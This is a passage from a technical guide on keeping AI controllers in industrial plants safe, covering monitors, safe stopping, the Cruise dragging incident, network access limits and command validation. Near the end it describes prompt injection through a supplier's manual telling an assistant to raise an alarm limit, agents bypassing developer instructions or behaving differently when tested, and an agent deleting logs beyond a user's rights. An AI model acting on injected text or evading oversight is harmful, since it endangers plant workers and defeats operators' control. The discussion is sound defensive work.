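Conditions in a process plant usually change more slowly than a robot moves, so safety checks have more time to work. Google DeepMind's 2018 post *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes one of the best-known examples. Since 2016, an AI had recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to use them. In the new version, the AI controlled the cooling directly.

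Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against separate limits. Operators could end AI control at any time, and the cooling would return to its conventional rules.

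Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when the system started several months earlier. The company measured these savings itself, against performance before AI control. It also said it had kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability.

DeepMind later tested a related controller with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. These figures also come from the developers, but they are probably a better guide for an ordinary building than Google's 30%.

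In early 2022, a reinforcement learning AI from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial controls, ran a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant owned by JSR. The column separates liquids by their boiling points. Conventional automatic control hadn't been able to manage it, so experienced operators had been adjusting its valves by hand. The AI had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. It controlled only this part of the plant.

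The business became ENEOS Materials, which adopted the system for regular use in 2023 after a longer trial. The supplier and ENEOS Materials reported that the system used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure is the companies' own, and a column that already had good automatic control would have less to gain. In 2025, Yokogawa announced that Aramco had deployed several of Yokogawa's AI controllers to work together at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

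These results show that an AI can be useful within limits, but energy savings are a poor measure of how well the limits work. Plant operators would also want to know how often the limits blocked a command and whether any of the blocked commands would have been dangerous.

### How the protection can fail

The vehicle's monitor assumes that full braking slows it by 1.5 metres per second every second. If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as effective, the vehicle needs 1.5 metres to stop instead of 0.75. If the monitor triggers braking only when the shelf is 0.75 metres away, the vehicle would hit it at about 1.1 metres per second, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

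Engineers can design for a wet floor and start braking at 1.5 metres, but the vehicle will then stop 0.75 metres short when the floor is dry. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that calculate a range of possible outcomes instead of one. This protects people as long as the real outcome is within the range, which it may not be if an overloaded vehicle is on an oily slope.

A monitor also needs accurate measurements. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible. A sensor that puts the shelf 400 metres away in a 60-metre aisle would fail this check. A 10 cm error would pass, but it is enough to cause a collision if the vehicle was going to stop 5 cm from the shelf. If the monitor and the AI use the same sensor, both can make the same mistake, so the monitor needs a separate sensor, preferably of a different type.

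When the F-16 system detects that one of its supporting systems has failed, it doesn't intervene, because the pilot is normally still flying. A driverless vehicle whose monitor fails usually has to stop, and some machines can't simply be switched off.

Limits can also be so tight that the AI has little left to do. If an AI saves 10% of a plant's energy but the fallback is in control 40% of the time, the saving drops to about 6%. To find out whether the AI is worth keeping, operators can run the fallback alone for a while and compare the results.

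People may turn off a protection system that intervenes unnecessarily. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make F-16 crews do so. The designers therefore ranked the requirements "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and used the results to decide how late the system should act. A factory could observe how close experienced drivers come to shelves before deciding how much clearance a vehicle should keep.

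Limits on movement also can't prevent errors like the misplaced drum of acid. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) imagine a care robot that has to visit three rooms and offer water. A speed limit would keep its movements gentle but wouldn't stop it from entering a room during a medical procedure. They argue that such a robot needs separate checks on its plan, its surroundings and its movements, because the information each check needs becomes available at a different time.

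Extra checks don't make the whole system as reliable as the best of them. If the plan is acceptable 99% of the time, the surroundings are then suitable 98% of the time, and the movements are then safe 99.9% of the time, all three are right in only

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.999 = 96.9%

of tasks. The three checks could run on one computer, but each would still need its own evidence.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested software that checks a robot's actions against written rules about what it may do. The software blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions in 1,000 simulated trials. When conditions changed after an action had started, the robot still continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the software. Approving an action only at the start is therefore not enough, especially as some robot models plan a whole series of movements from one camera image.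 Although these results come from simulation, a 22.2% failure rate would be too high even for SIL 1.

### When the monitor is a neural network

A neural network can safely serve as the fallback if a conventional program checks its output. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the controllers can be unverified neural networks. The fallback proposes a complete manoeuvre, and the program checks that it would end safely. If the next proposal fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. The paper proves that the design is safe and applies it to groups of F-16 aircraft, where it prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and correct information about their positions.

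The problem is harder when a network supplies that information, as in Neuromeka's uncertified monitor at the motor-soldering cell. Even a correct formula for separation distance can't protect a person the network hasn't detected. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a network report how uncertain it is and the conditions in which its answer should be reliable. When it can't identify what is in view, it should report "unknown" so that the rest of the system can slow down or stop. This is a research agenda, not a tested product, and it can't help when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

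If a neural network judges directly whether a command is safe, engineers have even less to check, because there is no stopping-distance formula to verify. If the network was trained on the same data as the AI, both could also fail in the same situations.

SIL 2 requires very high reliability, with at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. Suppose people approach a robot 30 times an hour and the network misses one approach in 10,000. It would miss 0.003 an hour, or about one every two weeks of continuous running, which is 3,000 times the SIL 2 limit. Some missed approaches would be harmless because the robot was moving away, but nearly all of them would have to be harmless to meet the limit.

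A plant can avoid depending on the network by letting it add restrictions on the robot but never remove them. A certified scanner could stop the robot whenever anyone came within 1.19 metres, while the network slowed the robot earlier if someone seemed to be heading towards it. If the network missed that person, the scanner would still stop the robot. The plant would lose some output, because the network could never keep the robot working when the scanner required it to stop.

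## Stopping a machine safely

Most of the protections described so far end by stopping a machine. People's safety then depends on how much energy is left in the machine and what happens to that energy. Anyone can safely unplug an inspection camera. A robot arm usually has brakes that lock its joints when the power goes off, so it stays where it is. But a magnetic gripper that loses its current drops whatever it was carrying, a two-legged robot falls over, and the contents of a chemical reactor keep reacting after the stirrer or cooling pump stops.

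Some machines also keep moving after the power goes off. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the working area while an axis coasts to rest. A cutting wheel that turns 3,000 times a minute and slows steadily over 20 seconds makes another 500 turns, so its gate should stay locked until the wheel has stopped.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping.

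| Category | What happens | When it fits a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | The control system has a fault, or the arm has exceeded a safety limit |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm, then the power goes off | Someone opens the gate, and the motors and controls still work |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm and the power stays on | The arm has to pause, for example to wait for a part |

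In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A welding arm with its torch inside a door frame could then hit the frame. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. ABB's *What is a safety stop?* recommends controlled stops because they cause less wear and make it easier to restart production. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that category 0 stops can wear out the joint brakes.

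A category 1 stop relies on motors and controls that may themselves have failed. ABB's *Product manual* describes a controller that uses the motors to slow the arm and removes their power after about one second. If the motors failed to slow an arm moving at 1 metre per second, and nothing else stopped it, the arm would travel about a metre before the power went off. The separation distance of 1.19 metres calculated earlier allowed only 0.15 metres for braking. Category 0 is therefore the better choice when the motors or controls are at fault, even if the arm may damage a part.

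Category 2 is convenient because the arm can resume without a restart, but a fault could make the arm move while somebody is close. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for stopping a machine when there is danger. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* likewise lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency and protective stops.

A learned controller can make a category 1 stop less predictable. A conventional program contains the whole path, but a learned controller may have sent only the next few positions, leaving the robot's ordinary controller to work out the rest of the stopping movement. The plant should therefore measure how far the arm travels before it stops when the AI is running it.

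### Robots that fall over

None of the three stop categories suits a two-legged robot well. Categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off, so the robot falls. Category 2 keeps it standing, but only while its battery, motors and balance control work, and a failure in one of those may be the reason for the stop.

Some humanoid robots now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. If the centre of mass of a 90 kg robot drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases

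90 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 617 joules,

roughly 2,000 times the energy of the worst blow calculated for the motor-soldering arm. A robot 1.8 metres tall could land on anyone within a circle of about 10 square metres. Makers told the newspaper they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. That is weak evidence of safety, because humanoids are only starting to enter workplaces.

Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 80 kg robot first tries to recover its balance if, for example, a knee joint stops responding. If it can't, it collapses onto itself. This should greatly reduce the area where the robot can land, though it could still crush the foot of someone standing beside it. A controlled collapse also requires some working joints, so a complete loss of power is harder to handle than the failure of one knee.

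Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery and electronics. Its co-founder says the robot "will not fall", and the physics mostly supports this. If a 100 kg robot holds a 10 kg box 1.2 metres from its centre, the combined centre of mass moves only 11 cm, so it stays above a reasonably wide base. A steep ramp or a collision could still tip the robot over, and it can't climb stairs.

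Agility, an American company, has robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. The cage protects people if a robot falls, but it also means the robots can't share a workspace with them. NVIDIA, which sells the computer involved, reports that Agility is developing a system to detect people nearby. The system would need a long range, because a robot that took three seconds to crouch would have to start while a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second was still 4.8 metres outside the area where it could fall.

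Existing standards mostly don't cover this hazard. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

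The standard was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). By June 2026, ISO had started consulting on a committee draft, and Mint reports that the panel expects to publish by mid-2028. The standard will cover only the robot, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Part 2 will cover fitting the robot into a particular workplace. Until both exist, a plant that buys a humanoid has to work out for itself what the robot should do when it fails.

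### The minimal-risk condition for vehicles

A driverless vehicle that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal-risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE's definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

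Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, chose how its cars would stop according to the failure. If a malfunction threatened a car's ability to drive, the car pulled over at the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually and steered away from places such as intersections. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane. Stopping sooner after a worse failure makes sense, because a car with a badly damaged driving system is more likely to hit something on the way to the kerb.

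According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, after a collision the software chose whether to pull over or stay still based partly on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Misjudging either could therefore make the car move when it should have stayed where it was.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators. It filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The times below come from Exponent's analysis.

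| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
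| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The car had tracked the woman correctly as she crossed its lane. After the Nissan hit her, the software identified her only intermittently, and for the last 0.3 seconds before impact it didn't recognise her as a pedestrian. The car braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

The decision to pull over came from two further errors. At the moment of impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the collision could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which triggered a stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software tried to move the car further over. Correcting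 either error would probably have kept the car where it was.

A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped when it did only because her body resisted its movement and the wheels turned at different speeds. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would have known that something had happened and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Koopman is more critical of the first impact, because the car could have avoided her by braking the moment she landed in its lane. The software would have had to react instantly to do that, but braking slightly later might still have made the impact less severe.

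The second movement is harder to defend, because the car dragged an injured person along the road at up to 12 km/h and left her trapped underneath. Koopman writes that it "undoubtedly led to a severe increase in pedestrian injury". California's Department of Motor Vehicles said more cautiously that the manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The stopping rules worked as designed, but they relied on wrong information about where she was.

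In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Koopman recommends that a vehicle not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be underneath. He also recommends that it wait briefly for remote staff to connect. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already started moving again after stopping for only a twentieth of a second.

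Waiting can block traffic, and Koopman suggests that complaints about stranded Cruise cars may have influenced the design. A stationary car mostly causes delays on a street with a 40 km/h limit, but it could cause a second crash on a freeway, so the same rule might not suit a truck there.

Cruise's staff made matters worse by not telling regulators plainly about the dragging. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the staff had tried to show the full video and had said nothing when poor internet connections interrupted it. It found no proof that they intended to mislead, but Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

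### Exit states for each phase of work

The Cruise car had several ways to stop and used the wrong one. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. A factory can reduce the risk of a machine stopping the wrong way by choosing an exit state in advance for each phase of the job. An exit state is the condition the machine should reach if it has to break off its work. Plants may already have suitable exit states in PackML, a set of standard states for packaging machines, in ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, or in the positions valves take when they lose power. Engineers still have to check that these cover everything the AI can do.

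He also distinguishes a hazard from a withdrawal of permission. For example, a supervisor may cancel a robot's task while the robot is carrying a 20 kg casting. If nobody is near, the robot can lower the casting 0.8 metres to a bench at 0.25 metres per second, which takes 3.2 seconds. If somebody walks in, they could cover more than 5 metres in that time, so the arm should stop at once and hold the casting. This requires a gripper that keeps its hold without power.

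The batch reactor described earlier needs a different way of stopping safely at each stage. While it is filling with the first ingredients, closing the inlet may be enough. During the acid feed, the plant should close the acid valve but keep the stirrer and cooling running under conventional control. After the feed, closing a valve no longer helps, and the safest option is to keep stirring and cooling until the reaction has finished.

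The time allowed depends on how close the process is to its limit. If the batch is at 35 °C, the limit is 40 °C and the temperature can't rise faster than 0.2 °C per second, the plant has 25 seconds. If it takes 5 seconds to detect the problem, 1 to send the signal and 4 to close the valve, that leaves a margin of 15 seconds. Acid already in the vessel will use up some of that margin. At 39 °C the plant would have only 5 seconds, so a 10-second response would be too slow.

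The table gives possible exits for four machines, with times based on the examples used so far.

| Machine | If the power simply goes off | Exit state | Time allowed | Who authorises restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | The arm brakes but may hit the workpiece | Stopped on its path, with motor power and welding current off | About 0.4 seconds, including reaction time | The operator, from outside the closed gate |
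| Walking robot | It falls | Crouched on the floor, then power off | 3 seconds, before anyone is within reach | A technician who has checked its joints and balance |
| Reactor during acid feed | Stirring and cooling stop, but the reaction continues | Acid valve shut, stirring and cooling on | 25 seconds at 35 °C | The shift supervisor, after checking the batch |
| Truck at 90 km/h | It may keep rolling without steering or drive | Stopped out of traffic, or in its lane if it can't steer reliably | At least 5.5 seconds to brake, longer to leave the lane | Staff who have confirmed that nobody is under or near it |

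Anyone nearby should be able to order an emergency stop, and they have to know how. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over the fence around a robot he was repairing and accidentally started it, and its arm crushed him. Opening the fence would have cut the power, but his colleagues didn't know that, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026). Slower, planned stops can be left to operators and supervisory software. An AI may request any kind of stop, but it shouldn't be able to cancel or delay one.

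Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the machine does with the approved plan. The plant should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors or valves, and who approved the exit. Random tests can miss a short dangerous phase. If stopping is dangerous during only 2 seconds of a robot's 60-second cycle, there is an 18% chance that 50 random tests will all miss those 2 seconds. Engineers should therefore also stop the machine at each change of phase, such as when the gripper has just lifted a load.

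### Restarting

The 1996 dye-factory explosion followed workers' decision to restart the acid feed while the batch was too cold. Stopping the feed had been reasonable, but whoever authorised the restart would have needed to check the temperature and make sure that unreacted material hadn't built up.

ABB explains that operators of a robot arm need only restore motor power after a safety stop. This is convenient, but restoring power doesn't show that the cause of the stop is gone or that everyone has left the cell. In a safer procedure, somebody removes the cause, checks the cell and closes the gate, resets the safety system from outside, and only then gives a start command.

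A technician working inside the cell also needs a way to keep anyone else from restarting the robot. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's accident insurers, calls for a lockable mode switch with a key that can be removed in any position, so the technician can select a manual mode and take the key into the cell. The guidance also accepts access codes if they are equally safe, but a code that the whole shift knows would not give the same protection.

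When an AI controls the robot, the plant should also clear any movements still waiting to run, because somebody may have moved the part or left a tool on the bench while the robot was stopped. A plan based on an old camera image may no longer be safe. The robot should take a new image and plan again, and its first movements should be slow enough for the operator to stop it.

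## Limiting what the AI can reach through plant networks

The batch reactor's AI sends its temperature settings over a network. The same network may connect the valve controllers, the alarms, the engineers' computers and the automatic shutdown. If the AI's computer can reach all of these, a hazard analysis that covers only bad temperature settings is incomplete. The plant's staff have to decide what the AI may read, what it may change, and what it can't reach. Engineers call the computers and networks that control physical equipment operational technology (OT).

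### Four levels of access

| What the AI can do | Possible result of an error or attack at the reactor | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Read plant data | Secret recipes leak, or an intruder gets in through the AI's connection | One-way data transfer |
| Recommend a setting | An operator enters a bad temperature | Human approval, with a separate instrument to check against |
| Write a setting | A bad temperature takes effect at once | A short list of permitted commands with value limits, and a separate account for the AI |
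| Change controller code or safety logic | The limits themselves disappear | No write connection from the AI, and engineers who review and load all code |

Even if an AI only reads plant data, an intruder who takes over its server could reach the plant through an ordinary network link, which carries traffic both ways. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, recommends pushing data out of the OT network so that the AI never needs standing access to it. A plant can enforce this with a data diode, which has a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing on the AI's server can send a signal back.

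A data diode works well for an AI that predicts when a pump will need repair. It also works for one that recommends settings, as long as the operator reads them on a separate screen and enters them by hand. But an AI that sets a temperature itself needs a connection into the plant.

That connection can be very narrow. A gateway, a computer that passes on only approved traffic, could accept just one kind of command from the reactor AI, a new temperature target. During the acid feed it might accept only targets from 30 to 40 °C, changes of no more than 1 °C, and one change every five minutes. Raising the target from 30 to 40 °C would then take at least 45 minutes, which gives an operator time to notice. The gateway would reject everything else, including commands its designers hadn't thought of.

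The AI also needs its own account. If it uses an operator's password, the plant's records can't show whether the AI or the operator changed a setting, and staff can't cut off the AI without locking out the operator. Even with a separate account, people may use the AI to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, gives the example of an AI agent that installs software updates. An employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account permits this, even though the employee's doesn't. In a plant, a trainee could get an alarm limit changed the same way, so the gateway should check the permissions of whoever made the request as well as the AI's.

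Access to controller code is the most dangerous kind, because the code may contain the limits that make the other kinds acceptable. If an AI deletes the 40 °C limit, the controller will accept a target of 60 °C. The safety controller, which runs the automatic shutdown, should therefore have no connection through which the AI can write to it, though it can still send its status out. Many safety controllers also have a key switch that blocks program changes, but this helps only if staff don't leave the key in the programming position.

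### Network zones under IEC 62443

IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems, calls for dividing a plant's network into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. The plant decides what each conduit may carry and blocks the rest.

The reactor could have four zones: the safety controller, the valve controllers and operators' screens, the AI's server, and the business network. It needs only three conduits:

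- from the safety controller to the operators' screens, for status reports;
- between the valve controllers and the AI's server, for readings in one direction and temperature targets in the other;
- from the AI's server to the business network, for production reports.

An undivided network of 200 devices has 19,900 pairs that could communicate, far too many to review. Dividing the network into zones reduces that number, but equipment inside a zone can usually still communicate freely, so putting the AI's server in the same zone as the valve controllers would remove most of the benefit.

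Engineers also describe plant networks by level, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Some controllers now run small trained models, for example to detect abnormal readings. Network rules can't separate these models from the controller's outputs, so the controller itself must be designed to keep them apart.

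New equipment can also add unplanned connections. CISA warns that some devices have built-in AI that needs the internet, and advises buyers to ask whether the AI can run without the supplier's cloud and whether operators can turn it off. If a camera sends its images to the manufacturer, that connection is a conduit, even if the plant's drawings don't show it.

The standards don't yet fully cover AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Belliardi points out that conventional security relies on fixed roles, while an agent can change its role. For example, an agent might read maintenance records and later order parts. Two agents with separate accounts would be safer than one with both sets of permissions. IEC is preparing a series on industrial agents, IEC 63718, and revising several parts of IEC 62443. Belliardi thinks security standards for factories that use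 a lot of AI are more urgent than safety standards, and further behind.

### What security agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance came from CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and its Australian counterpart. They wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and has four principles:

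1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to work with it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job better than established technology, and control what suppliers do with plant data.
3. Decide who is responsible for the AI, and test it away from production first.
4. Keep people in oversight, and make sure the plant can return to conventional or manual control.

CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. This clearly rules out letting a language model decide when to shut down a reactor, but it is harder to apply when a model affects safety indirectly. For example, a model that ranks maintenance jobs could put a relief-valve inspection last, although nobody asked it for a safety decision. The plant could avoid this by keeping inspections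 of safety equipment on a fixed schedule that the model can't change.

The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because a problem can grow before operators notice it. For a slow process with a conventional shutdown, the narrow gateway described above may make it reasonable to let the AI act alone between checks, but this would be harder to justify for a machine that can hurt somebody within a second.

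Several of the same agencies later published stricter guidance on agents built on language models; A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* gives the date as 1 May 2026. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. The guidance is mainly about office IT, but controlling a reactor is plainly not a low-risk task.

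Other recent guidance covers zero trust, which means assuming an attacker may already be inside the network and continually checking every user, device and message. CISA and other US departments applied it to OT in April 2026, and the NSA followed in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the NSA cautions that old equipment may not support the necessary checks. For example, if a controller executes any correctly formatted command and has no way to verify the sender, a gateway in front of it has to do the checking.

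### One command from decision to action

A command can pass every check on sender, type and value and still be dangerous, because the plant may have changed since the AI chose it. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues call this the execution gap in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Their main example is an assembly station whose conveyor has stopped while the station waits. A planner built on a language model takes about a second to decide to restart it, and the command may then wait for an operator's confirmation. If somebody pauses the line to clear a jam during that time and the command still goes through, the conveyor may start while that person's hands are in it.

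Their software, XAIR, requires the planner to send its assumptions along with the command. In its most protective form, the process has four steps:

1. The planner sends the restart command, the time of the decision, how long the decision stays valid, and two conditions: the line is in run mode and the gripper is open.
2. XAIR adds any conditions the plant's operators have made compulsory, then checks the command's age and all the conditions against a stored copy of the plant's state.
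3. A gateway repeats the check just before releasing the command. It also checks whether the relevant part of the plant's state has changed since step 2, using a version number that goes up with every change.
4. The controller compares the version number sent with the command with its own, in the same cycle in which it would start the conveyor. If the numbers differ, the conveyor stays still.

The last step is necessary because the stored copy is always slightly out of date. Suppose the line is running at version 7 when the gateway checks it. An operator pauses the line, which makes it version 8, but the copy still shows version 7 for a few milliseconds. The gateway releases the command, and only the controller has the information to reject it. If the operator then resumes the line, the version becomes 9. The controller still rejects the command, because the planner chose it before the pause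 and the parts may have moved.

D'Agati and colleagues tested this on simulated and physical computer networks by pausing the line at chosen moments after sending a command. They compared the version check with an ordinary interlock, which checks only whether the line is running at that instant. The table gives results from their main test network, where the gateway had already checked every command against the stored copy.

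| Final check in the controller | Commands that acted on a paused line | Commands that ran after a pause and resume |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Ordinary interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version number | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The researchers deliberately placed the pauses close to the commands, so the figure of 567 doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a factory. The length of the dangerous interval is more informative. On the main network, at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after a command was sent came too late to stop it. On a local Wi-Fi network, the same was true of pauses made 20 to 40 milliseconds after. The zeros follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The controllers were software with no motors attached, and the method still needs a trial on a real production line.

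The check can block good commands too. If a single version number covers the whole plant, any new sensor reading changes it. With *λ* random changes a second and *t* seconds between the two checks, the chance of wrongly rejecting a valid command is

1 − e^(−*λt*).

At an average of 50 changes a second, the chance of at least one change in the 10 milliseconds between checks is about 39%. On the main test network, a plant-wide version number blocked 64% of valid commands when an unrelated value changed 100 times a second. A version number that covered only the values the command depended on blocked none. But when commands depended on a pressure that kept changing without crossing its limit, 37% of them failed even with this narrower number. The solution was to change the number only when a condition became true or false.

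XAIR can't enforce a condition that nobody declares. When the planner left out the condition about run mode, the software released its command after every pause. Making the condition compulsory blocked all these commands. Operators therefore have to write the important conditions themselves, especially if the planner is a language model that may omit one without warning. The conditions also have to be in the right place. If a command depends on a recipe stored in another computer, the controller can check only its own part, and a short gap remains for the rest.

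Stop commands should skip the checks that other commands go through, since a delayed or rejected stop could hurt somebody. XAIR lets them through without checking any conditions and cancels earlier commands to the same machine. In one test, this cancellation reduced the number of restart commands sent after a stop from 238 out of 330 to none. Emergency stops don't pass through the software.

The longer a command waits before it takes effect, the more a plant needs to check it again. In production records from one workshop, fewer than 1% of decisions were out of date within a minute, except for those made just as a machine became idle. After an hour, between 5% and 43% were out of date, depending on how the work was scheduled. A recommendation left on an operator's screen over a lunch break therefore needs a new check before it takes effect, even if the operator approves it.

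### Language models that write code or operate plant software

Low ability protects a plant less when the AI is a general-purpose language model. A model bought to summarise maintenance records may also be able to write controller code, search a network and compose messages to staff.

Attackers already use this breadth against the kind of equipment plants rely on. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports a US government warning that attackers were using AI to generate scripts for breaking into Siemens S7 controllers. In November 2026, CISA said that AI agents had made attacks faster and more numerous without changing the basic methods, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. A plant therefore can't assume that its maintenance assistant is unable to attack it, though these reports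 don't show that the assistant would.

An outsider may also be able to redirect a language model through the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a supplier's manual could contain a hidden line telling the assistant to raise an alarm limit. An inspection camera doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't treat the words on a label as instructions. Telling the model to ignore injected instructions is weak protection. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may bypass their developers' instructions and may behave differently during testing. A temperature limit therefore belongs in the gateway, where the model can't alter it, and not only in the model's instructions.

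Reviewing each of the model's permissions separately can miss risks that arise when they are combined. An assistant that can read process data and send email can send that data to a competitor, though each permission may look harmless. With ten tools, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three steps, so removing tools is easier than testing every sequence.

Language models are attractive in a plant both for operating its software and for writing code for its controllers. A model that operates plant software makes new decisions all day, so it needs a live connection and every protection described so far. Writing code is easier to control, because the model can do it on a computer with no connection to the plant. Engineers can then read the program, run it on a simulated controller and load it themselves. Once loaded, it is an ordinary program that gives the same output for the same inputs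 and internal state. CISA expects more devices to use AI that can modify how they control themselves, which would remove this advantage.

The model that writes the code is less predictable. Language models usually have some randomness built in, so the same request can produce a good program one day and a faulty one the next. Engineers therefore have to check each program rather than approve the model once and trust whatever it writes afterwards. General programming tests are a poor guide to how often its programs will be wrong, because a controller also has to cope with failed sensors, power cuts and being switched to manual control.

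A plant could get a better figure by giving the model 100 of the plant's past change requests and having engineers check the results for dangerous mistakes. Even if they found none, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%, by the 95% confidence formula that D'Agati and colleagues use for their tests. At that rate, a plant that makes 20 program changes a year could have up to about three dangerous ones every four years if nobody reviewed the changes.

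## Giving people a supervisory role they can perform

Human oversight jobs differ in the information, time, authority and skill they require. An engineer who reviews controller code from a language model can spend a day on it, run it in a simulator and refuse to load it, while an operator who watches a robot arm may have one second and a stop button. A person who lacks any of the things a job requires can't do it, even if the procedures clearly assign it to them.

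### Four kinds of supervision

| What the person does | Information | Time | Authority | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action, such as a new reactor temperature | The proposal, the reason for it and a separate instrument reading | As long as a proper check takes, while the AI waits | To refuse, even if production stops | Choosing a temperature without the AI |
| Watches and interrupts, for example beside a robot arm | A live view of the machine and its limits | Less than the time until somebody gets hurt | To stop the machine without asking anyone | Recognising trouble early |
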